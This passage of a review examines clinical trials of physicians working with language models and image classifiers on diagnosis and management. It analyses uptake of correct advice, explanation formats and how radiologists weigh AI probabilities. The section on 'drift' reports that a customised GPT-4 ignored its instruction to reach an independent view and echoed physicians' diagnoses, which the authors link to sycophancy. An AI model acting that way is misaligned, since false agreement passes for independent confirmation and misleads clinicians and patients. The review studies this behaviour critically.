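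Physicians who never paste in the case don't see GPT-4's best answer, and a better prompt or a built-in tool would fix that. A better prompt might not help physicians who under-rely on the AI by rejecting a correct answer they have seen. The researchers saved the transcripts but didn't publish a count of how often each happened. They also didn't collect the first answers needed to calculate an uptake rate. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review for surgeons, makes a similar point about overconfidence, but the trial did not establish that overconfidence caused the small gain.

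In the trial, physicians who already used language models more than once a month scored an estimated 5 points higher with GPT-4 (−7 to 16), while the others scored half a point lower (−8 to 7). This fits the training explanation, but the intervals are too wide for it to be strong evidence. A proper test of it has to vary how physicians work with the model, as later trials did.

GPT-4 received the complete case and a refined prompt in the AI-alone arm, but whatever a physician chose to type in the assisted arm. The performance gap between the two arms therefore combines the effect of worse prompts with the effect of physicians overruling good advice.

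### The trial on management decisions

The same group ran a similar trial on management, which means deciding which tests to order, whether to treat a patient and how to weigh the risks. Often there is no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeat scans may be best for someone with a short life expectancy.

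Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomized 92 physicians, half to GPT-4 plus usual resources and half to usual resources alone. The physicians had an hour for up to five cases adapted from a medical podcast. They saw each case in sections and could not change earlier answers after seeing new information. In one case, a 72-year-old who had just had their gallbladder removed developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rubric offered 23 points for decisions about the initial tests, blood thinners and follow-up.

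A panel of five, including two generalists and two specialists, wrote each case's rubric and gave credit for every answer they considered reasonable, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. For the AI-alone arm, the researchers again refined a zero-shot prompt and pasted in the cases and questions, and blinded graders scored the output. This time they ran each case five times, for 25 answers in total.

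The table gives median scores for the diagnosis trial and mean scores for the management trial. The differences come from statistical models that allow for variation between physicians and cases, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the scores shown.

| | Diagnosis trial (2024) | Management trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
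| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Assisted minus unassisted physicians (95% CI) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| GPT-4 alone minus unassisted physicians | 16 points (2 to 30) | 7.3 points (−0.7 to 15.4) |
| GPT-4 alone minus assisted physicians | Not reported | 0.9 points (−7.2 to 9.0) |
| Change in time per case with GPT-4 | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

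In the management trial, GPT-4 clearly helped physicians, which is weak complementarity. The trial showed no sign of strong complementarity, since the assisted physicians scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. But that comparison is imprecise. The assisted physicians could truly have been 9 points worse than GPT-4 or 7 points better, and either difference would be larger than the benefit they got from using GPT-4.

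The benefit may partly reflect longer answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) warned in the preprint of *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better only because they wrote more, since language models tend to write more than people do and the rubric did not penalise wrong answers. For the published version, they adjusted the scores for length, and the gain fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). This adjustment can't settle whether length explains the gain, because a physician who thinks of more good options will also write more. Adjusting for the extra time left a gain of 5.4 points.

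One of the researchers also rated every response for potential harm without knowing who had written it. He judged 4.2% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 and 2.9% from those without it highly likely to cause harm. He judged that 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively, could have caused severe harm. Goh and colleagues (2025) concluded that GPT-4 made little or no difference to harm.

### Why the two trials gave different results

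Access to GPT-4 may have had the same effect in both trials. The gain was 2 points in the diagnostic trial and 6.5 points in the management trial, but given the uncertainty in both estimates, the difference could be anywhere from about −3 to 12 points. The comparison is also rough because the two rubrics measure different things. The management trial had more physicians and more completed cases, so it was better able to detect a modest gain.

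In the management trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher than unassisted physicians on the questions that asked for a diagnosis (3.1 to 21.0), a larger gain than the 6.1 points on management questions. This is evidence against the view that GPT-4 helps physicians with management but not with diagnosis.

The two trials differ more clearly in GPT-4's own performance. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored far above the physicians, so they could have gained a lot by copying it, but they gained little. In the management trial, it scored about 7 points above unassisted physicians, and physicians who used it nearly closed that gap with a 6.5-point gain. GPT-4 also missed more than half of the available points there, which left physicians room to add things it had overlooked. They may have done so while dropping some of its good suggestions, or they may have followed it closely. The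 average scores are consistent with either explanation.

The format of the cases may have mattered too. A physician who uses a chatbot like a search engine gets little help with a diagnosis that depends on putting the whole case together. The same habit might work better when the case is presented in sections, each with its own questions. Physicians in the management trial also had basic instruction and live technical support, while those in the diagnosis trial had no explicit training in prompting. Physicians in the management trial took longer with GPT-4, possibly because they engaged with it more.

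All of these explanations are guesses, because the researchers changed several things at once and randomized physicians only within each trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* likewise does not establish whether the task, the available information, the scoring or the interaction caused the difference.

### Newer models on the same cases

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is an old model, and its scores in these trials don't show what current models can do. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and when Brodeur and colleagues ran it on the five management cases, its median score was 89%. In the original trial, the medians were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it.

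GPT-4 had already scored 92% on the six diagnostic cases in 2023, which left little room to improve and makes the cases of little use for comparing later models. The median for o1-preview was 97%, and its estimated lead of 4.4 points over GPT-4 had an interval from −19.0 to 27.7.

Comparisons of o1-preview with the original trials also have weaknesses. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, a 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, reused the trials' rubrics and compared o1-preview's scores with those already recorded. The graders marked only o1-preview's answers for these cases, so they presumably knew that a model had written them, whereas graders in the original trials were blinded. The preprint's management score of 86% came from one run per case, which the team later increased to three.

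No physician in these experiments worked with o1-preview. The assisted scores of 76% and 41% come from physicians using GPT-4, many of whom had hardly used a chatbot before. Comparing them with the scores of o1-preview alone mixes the effect of removing the physician with the effect of changing the model. Physicians using o1-preview might have closed the gap by accepting its better answers, or fallen further behind by rejecting them.

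## Diagnosis trials that changed how doctors and the model work together

In the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians could use GPT-4 but had to work out how for themselves, and few pasted in the whole case. Later trials made sure physicians saw the model's full answer. They differed in who answered first, whether the physicians had training, and how the model explained its answer.

### Comparing the doctor's answer with the model's

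*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) followed up that trial with the same six vignettes and rubric. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings) worked on the cases for an hour, using a customized GPT-4 instead of ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers customized the model without retraining it, using a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation). They instructed it to analyse the case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's. The comparison listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique. The physician could then discuss the case with the model.

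The researchers randomized physicians to one of two orders:

- **AI first (27 physicians):** They pasted in the vignette and saw the model's answer before writing their own. The comparison was optional.
- **AI second (43 physicians):** They wrote their own answer using their usual resources, then pasted it in with the vignette. They saw the model's analysis and the comparison, and either kept or revised their answer.

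Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% without AI. The estimated gains over working unassisted were 9.9 points (95% CI 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6), so both orders achieved weak complementarity. AI first was 3 points ahead of AI second, but the interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so the trial doesn't show which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI first led by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary results, so it is weaker evidence than a main outcome would be.

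The trial had no separate unassisted group, so the 75% is the average score of the AI-second physicians' first answers, given before they saw the model's output. This has the advantage of comparing the same people on the same cases. But physicians who know that help is coming may put less effort into a first answer, and anyone may improve on a second look at a case, even without help. Either effect would make the AI look more useful than it was. The unassisted physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, who were not expecting AI help, had a median score of 74%, which suggests that the first answers here were not unusually poor.

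Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to tailoring the model for collaboration, since the model alone and the unassisted physicians scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but other things changed too. A facilitator showed every group how to paste in the whole case, and only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% before. No group used ordinary ChatGPT after the same demonstration, so the trial can't separate the effect of the custom design from that of pasting in the whole case. The physicians who scored highest were in the AI-first group, where the comparison was optional.

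After physicians in the AI-second group saw the model's output, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

### Sampling the AI-alone score

Everett and colleagues took their AI-alone score from the AI-first group instead of running the model separately. Physicians in that group had pasted in only the vignette, so their reasoning did not influence the model's first response. Blinded graders scored 30 of these responses, five picked at random for each of the six vignettes.

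In this trial, the AI-alone score came from the same kind of output that the AI-first physicians saw. The comparison with assisted physicians is therefore fairer than in the earlier trial, where the researchers ran GPT-4 with a prompt that no physician used. If the AI-first physicians scored lower than the model, bad prompting does not explain the difference.

The system prompt called for five diagnoses and seven next steps, to broaden the physicians' thinking, but the answer form had room for only three of each, so the researchers scored the model's first three. The model had ranked its diagnoses by likelihood but had no instruction to rank the next steps, so the first three may not have been its best. If so, the AI-alone score is slightly too low.

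The published article gives three figures for that score: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All three also appear in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Most likely, the abstract rounds up the median and the results give the mean. The physicians' scores of 75%, 82% and 85% are means, so 87% is the right figure to compare them with. Everett and colleagues report that the AI alone was "not significantly different" (p = 0.20), but they don't say which group of physicians they compared it with or give a confidence interval.

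### The model's drift toward the doctor's answer

The system prompt instructed the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answer. The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the model often seemed not to, so the researchers checked this after the trial. They took 29 cases from each group, all from the same two vignettes, and counted how many of a physician's first three diagnoses also appeared in the model's supposedly independent list. The model had not seen a physician's answer in the AI-first group, so the overlap between its lists there and the AI-second physicians' diagnoses shows how often the two agree independently.

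| | AI first: model had not seen the physician's answer | AI second: model had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's diagnoses on the model's list | 3% of cases | 48% of cases |
| All of the physician's next steps on the model's list | 24% of cases | 52% of cases |

A language model generates its reply from all the text it has received, including any part it is told to ignore. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A safer design would send the model only the vignette, save its analysis, and then add the physician's answer.

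Drift matters because agreement between two opinions is stronger evidence for a diagnosis when the opinions are independent. A physician who enters a wrong diagnosis and finds it on the model's list might take that as confirmation, even though the model only repeated it. Drift also makes the model's errors overlap more with the physician's, which limits how much they can gain from working together.

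The check does not show that drift made the model less accurate. The model's list had room for five diagnoses, so it could have included the physician's three and still contained the correct diagnosis. The sample was also small and covered two vignettes, and the check relied on another model, GPT-4o, to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing.

Showing physicians the AI's answer first avoids this problem but creates the opposite risk, that they will anchor on it. Anchoring will often help when the model scores 87%, but it might hurt with a much weaker model. The small advantage of putting the AI first in this trial may therefore not apply elsewhere.

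### A fixed suggestion after the doctor's own answer

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler arrangement in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Their trial, REFINe, had 97 participants from nine countries. Most worked in France, and three-quarters were kidney specialists. The researchers randomized 44 participants to work without AI and 53 to work with it. Each participant could complete up to ten difficult kidney cases, which combined text with other kinds of data, and together they completed 556 case evaluations. Participants in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had generated in advance, and could then revise their answers. They could not chat with the model.

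The main measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the three that a participant listed:

- without AI: 37.2% (95% CI 31.6 to 43.0)
- with AI: 57.5% (51.3 to 63.5)
- GPT-5 alone: 77.1%

Assisted participants did much better than unassisted ones but much worse than GPT-5. Poor prompting can't explain the gap with GPT-5, since nobody in the AI group wrote a prompt. Answer length can't explain it either, because any answer that included the right diagnosis counted as correct.

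The study also recorded participants' first answers. In 178 evaluations, the first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these, an uptake rate of 48%, and left 93 wrong despite seeing the correct diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and suggest that doctors' ability to recognise a correct suggestion may limit results more than the model's accuracy does. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but they can't show why participants kept wrong answers. Some may have judged the suggestion implausible, while others may not have given it much thought.

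Participants changed only 1 of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after seeing an incorrect suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the rate of such changes when its suggestion was wrong is probably higher than 1 in 69. Even so, these participants were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, about 12 points below the group without AI. Randomization should have made the groups similar, so either the AI group happened to include weaker diagnosticians or its members tried less hard at first because they knew a suggestion was coming. If they tried less hard, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% exaggerates the benefit of the AI, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate. If they were weaker, the benefit is larger than 20 points. The same uncertainty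 applies to every trial that uses first answers as its unassisted baseline, including the one by Everett and colleagues.

Bentegeac and colleagues add that the group without AI had no other resources to consult, which probably made the AI's contribution look larger. Doctors who could consult a reference work might have scored higher than 37.2%.

A Chinese study of rare bone and muscle diseases, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 written cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. The three best models scored 90% alone. Part of the rise may come from having a second try, because the physicians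 saw the same cases twice on the same day and the study did not randomize anyone to work without the AI.

### Training doctors first

Goh and colleagues had suggested that training in prompting might help physicians get more from a model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues trained all their participants before the experiment began. The training lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes, according to an announcement by LUMS, the university where Qazi works.

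After training, 60 licensed physicians were randomly assigned to use either GPT-4o with conventional resources or conventional resources alone, and 58 completed the study. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and expert graders marked their reasoning and diagnoses. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

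In the paper's AI-alone comparison, GPT-4o scored 11.5 points higher (5.5 to 17.5) than the physicians using it, which puts its score at about 83%. These physicians had just spent 20 hours learning to use the tool. The difference is statistically clear, unlike the corresponding result from Everett and colleagues.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the result shows a critical need for AI education, and Bentegeac and colleagues cite the result as further support for preparing users. The trial shows what GPT-4o adds for trained physicians, but it can't show how much the training helped, because both groups received it. Untrained physicians might have gained less, or nearly as much. A trial of training would have to give the tool to both trained and untrained physicians. The unusually large gain may also be partly due to the physicians' low starting scores, since physicians who score 43% have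 far more to gain from a model that scores 83% than physicians who score 75% would.

According to LUMS, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors, which the AI seems to have missed". If doctors could tell in advance which cases those are, they could rely on their own judgement for them and on the model for the rest, and the team might outperform both. But the 31% figure could also arise by chance. If the gap between a physician's score and the model's averages 11.5 points in the model's favour and typically varies by about 23 points from case to case, the physician will score higher about 31% of the time with no special insight. A better test would be to describe the kind of case in which physicians do better, then see whether the pattern holds on new cases.

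### The format of the model's explanation

If doctors reject correct suggestions because they can't judge them, a better explanation might help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomized 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, which combine a short description with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three saw an answer that the researchers had generated with GPT-4 in advance, in one of three formats:

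- **Standard output:** one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five likeliest diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- **Chain of thought:** one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning leading to it

| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (80% if any of the five counts) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
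| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the chain-of-thought group clearly beat the radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, the chain-of-thought group gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. The differential-diagnosis group gave GPT-4's top answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether GPT-4's justification was also wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others.

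But changing the format also changed the advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with chain of thought, 15 with standard output and 13 with its top differential diagnosis, so some of the benefit could come from better advice instead of a better explanation. Chain of thought still came out ahead when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant advantage, though, in a stricter check limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, the radiologists scored 89.6% with standard output, 95.8% with differential diagnosis and 94.0% with chain of thought. That check discards the cases in which the formats differed most, so it doesn't refute the main result, but the evidence for chain of thought is weaker than the 12-point gain suggests.

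The figures for wrong advice also rest on very few cases. GPT-4's chain-of-thought answer was wrong in only four, and GPT-4 got different cases wrong under different formats. A radiologist may also reach the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 without being persuaded by it.

Other evidence on showing physicians the model's reasoning is mixed. In Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians each diagnosed five blood-disease cases, first alone, then after seeing a model's ten most likely diagnoses, and then after reading its reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved, but specialists did not. When the model's list left out the right diagnosis, physicians often did not improve, and some did worse.

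Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and the chain-of-thought group gave its diagnosis in 91% to 94% of those, so that group must have scored between about 73% and 80%. The radiologists without AI scored 12.2 points lower, which puts them between about 60% and 68%.

### How much of the gap each trial closed

The share of the gap closed is the gain from assistance divided by the AI's lead over unassisted doctors. At 0%, assistance makes no difference, and at 100%, assisted doctors match the AI.

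| Study | What doctors had | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Ordinary ChatGPT | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | Custom GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues | Custom GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Fixed GPT-5 suggestion | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
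| Li and colleagues | Fixed suggestion, mid-career doctors | 42% | 69% | 90% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed suggestion, senior doctors | 59% | 83% | 90% | 79% |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o after 20 hours of training | 43% | 71% | about 83% | 71% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Chain-of-thought explanation | 60–68% | 73–80% | 80% | at least 60% |

In every study after the first, assistance closed about half of the gap or more, but the assisted doctors did not score above the AI in any of them. The shares are rough. For example, using 90% as the AI-alone score in the trial by Everett and colleagues lowers that trial's shares from 58% and 83% to 47% and 67%.

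We can't use the table to rank the changes either, because the studies used different models, cases, doctors and scoring, and only two of them randomized doctors between ways of working with the AI. Everett and colleagues varied the order and found no clear difference overall. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format and found a difference that may partly reflect the quality of the advice. The closest comparison between studies is Everett and colleagues with Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and rubric. It suggests that having physicians give the model the whole case helps a good deal, though the physicians' greater experience with AI may also have contributed.

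A non-significant difference is not evidence of equality, especially in a trial as small as Everett and colleagues'. Their AI-first group appeared to perform about as well as the AI alone, and their abstract describes both groups as "not statistically different" from it.

The trial may have been too small to detect a real difference between the AI alone and the AI-second physicians. In the earlier trial, scores on individual cases had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the same is true here, and we treat all the answers as independent, a comparison of 30 AI outputs with 146 physician answers has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. If the model truly leads the AI-second physicians by 5 points, which is the gap between 87% and 82%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. The trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference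 between the two orders, not to compare either one with the AI alone.

To show that doctors with the AI are as good as the AI alone, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they will ignore, and claim equivalence only if the entire confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 3 points and the same assumptions, a study would need about 430 answers in each arm to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two truly equal arms, so thirty AI outputs on six cases are far too few.

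## Radiologists and dermatologists with image classifiers

An image classifier gives a probability that a condition is present in each image, which is simpler than the written answers doctors had to interpret from language models in the diagnosis trials. If doctors also state their judgements as probabilities, researchers can calculate how much the AI's probability should have changed a doctor's estimate and compare that with how much it did.

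Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. They first released the study in 2023 and have since revised it.

### The chest X-ray experiment

The 324 cases came from past patients of Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Radiologists assessed cases under four conditions: X-ray only, X-ray with the patient's history, X-ray with the AI's probabilities, and X-ray with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

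A patient's history can change a diagnosis. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely cause, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

For each patient, radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The researchers used three designs:

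| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and saw nobody twice |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it |

Designs 2 and 3 show how the AI's number changed a particular radiologist's view of a particular patient. In design 2, radiologists might remember the AI's number from an earlier session. The researchers checked for this and found that radiologists moved toward the AI's number only when they could see it in the current session. Design 3 can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look at the X-ray.

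Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests for only some patients. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with its history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability estimate was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with those specialists.

### How the AI alone compared with the radiologists

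The researchers compared the AI with each radiologist using the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's scored 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists.

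The radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, but on this measure even a good combination would have beaten the AI alone by only 0.03. Most of the potential benefit would have come from raising radiologists to the AI's level.

The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists also depends on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai specialists with the consensus of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the history and 48% if they had not. The specialists are probably the better standard, since they were more experienced and did not take part in the experiment.

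A study of sleep recordings has a similar weakness. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight practitioners to mark brief disruptions of sleep with and without AI. Both the AI alone and the assisted practitioners did better than unaided practitioners when scored against the clinical standard used to train the AI, but that standard favours the AI.

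### The average effect of assistance

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimated probability that a condition was present and the specialists' verdict (1 for present, 0 for absent). With only the X-ray, the average error was 0.226. Adding the AI's probabilities raised it by 0.003 (standard error 0.004). A change smaller than about two standard errors could plausibly be due to chance, so there is no sign of a benefit. Adding the patient's history lowered the error by 0.009 (standard error 0.004), or about 4%.

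The radiologists hadn't ignored the AI. Seeing its probabilities shrank the average gap between their numbers and its numbers by nearly a fifth. It seems odd that radiologists could move toward a more accurate source without becoming more accurate. The explanation is that gains on some cases cancelled losses on others:

- Assistance helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when its probability was in the middle of the range.
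- It helped when radiologists had been unsure, and hurt when they had been confident that a condition was absent.

Paying radiologists a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of AI assistance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited.

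### How a Bayesian reader would use the AI's probability

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A Bayesian radiologist would take three steps:

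1. She reads the case herself and states her odds.
2. She works out how strong the AI's evidence is. Among patients who look to her like this one, she asks how much more often the AI gives this number to those who have the condition than to those who don't. This is the likelihood ratio.
3. She multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio.

The comparison in step 2 has to be among patients she would judge similar, because she and the AI are reading the same X-ray. If a shadow has already raised her estimate, the AI's response to that shadow is not new evidence.

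The researchers allowed for departures from this ideal with two weights, written here as powers (the paper uses logarithms):

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b

For a Bayesian, b and d are both 1. A reader whose b is smaller than d gives the AI too little weight compared with her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also describe a second departure from Bayesian updating, signal dependence neglect, in which a reader uses a likelihood ratio for patients in general instead of for patients who look like this one, and so treats the AI's opinion as independent of hers.

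In the version of the model that best fits the data, radiologists make both mistakes, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

Here is an invented example. In a clinic where 20% of patients have pneumonia, a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray, notes that the patient has no cough, and estimates a 30% probability of pneumonia. The AI, which has only the X-ray, estimates 40%.

Her odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The AI's odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the average patient. For patients in general, then, the AI's number multiplies the odds by 0.67/0.25, or 2.67. What she should conclude depends on where the AI's number came from:

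- **It reflects something she missed, unrelated to anything she used.** Her odds should be 0.43 × 2.67 = 1.14, a probability of 53%.
- **It reflects only the shadow she has already considered.** The AI has told her nothing new, and she should stay at 30%.

A radiologist with the estimated weights reaches the same probability whether or not the AI has found something new. Her odds are 0.43^0.88 × 2.67^0.26, or about 0.61, which is a probability of 38%. That is too low if the AI has found something new and too high if it hasn't.

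The error can change what happens to the patient. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. By that standard, follow-up is worth recommending when the probability of the condition is above one-third. If the AI has added no information, the radiologist was right not to recommend follow-up at 30%, but seeing the AI's number leads her to recommend it.

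### Evidence for the two mistakes

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse. If she moves in the right direction but not far enough, she changes her decision only when a Bayesian would have changed it too. So underweighting can explain why radiologists gained little from the AI, but not why uncertain AI predictions made their decisions worse. Treating overlapping evidence as new can explain that, because it can move a radiologist too far or in the wrong direction.

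To estimate what a Bayesian would have concluded, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. They then compared the model's prediction with what the same radiologist said after seeing the AI's probabilities. They could do this only in designs 2 and 3, where radiologists read the same patient with and without AI.

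The researchers also grouped the readings by how a radiologist who ignored the overlap would revise her assessment, compared with a Bayesian. In 22.5% of readings, she would move in the opposite direction, and assistance raised the real radiologists' error by 0.042 (standard error 0.009). In 25.1%, she would move in the same direction but no further, and assistance lowered the error by 0.095 (0.012). In the rest, she would move in the same direction but further, and assistance raised the error by 0.032 (0.004). A Bayesian would have reduced the error in all three groups, by an average of about 0.08, or roughly a third of the radiologists' usual error.

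The evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight is stronger than the evidence that they ignored the overlap. Across three versions of the model, including two in which radiologists allow for the overlap, the weight on the AI ranged from 0.25 to 0.53, well below 1. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight. The conclusion that radiologists ignored the overlap depends on which version fits best, a comparison the researchers had not preregistered. It also assumes that a radiologist's unaided probabilities capture everything that she and the AI both noticed.

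Agarwal and colleagues do not establish whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken view of the AI. All of them had read about its accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate. General distrust is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Sending each case to the AI or the radiologist

If radiologists are bad at combining their own judgment with the AI's prediction, a hospital could instead use the AI's probability to decide whether the AI or a radiologist handles a case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best such policy for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's probability, they chose the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI, whichever had the lowest combined cost of errors and time. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's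 costs nothing.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a condition. Below about $100 per missed case, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without seeing the AI's probability.

When the AI predicted with high confidence that the condition was absent, its help improved radiologists' readings, but the AI alone still did better than the assisted radiologists. When its prediction was uncertain, unassisted radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing the prediction made their readings worse.

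The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read everything, because the AI handles 49% of cases. Such a system could beat both baselines without anyone combining the two opinions.

If radiologists were Bayesian, the best policy would give most cases to a radiologist with access to the AI once errors were expensive enough. Even at $10,000 per missed condition, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would always agree with it on those. The recommendation to have radiologists and the AI decide cases separately therefore depends on radiologists continuing to depart from Bayesian reasoning, which training or experience might change.

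These are calculations from readings that radiologists gave under other arrangements, since the experiment never ran a routed system. Radiologists who know that the AI has already taken the easy cases may expect the remaining ones to be harder and read them differently. Agarwal and colleagues raise this problem and cite a 2025 paper on it, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky. The calculations also treat one condition at a time. If the AI decides about opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for heart problems, the hospital saves much less time.

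### The reanalysis of six settings

According to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Agarwal and colleagues' radiologist readings are available on request through the Open Science Framework, and the patient cases are available under an agreement with Stanford. Khosravi and Huo used the readings from designs 2 and 3, with and without history, for four of their six settings. The other two came from a study of melanoma diagnosis.

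They scored every reading with a version of the Brier score, a rule for grading probabilities:

1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. A doctor who says 80% scores 0.96 if the condition is present and 0.36 if it is not. Because the rule squares the error, one confident mistake lowers the score more than several small ones.

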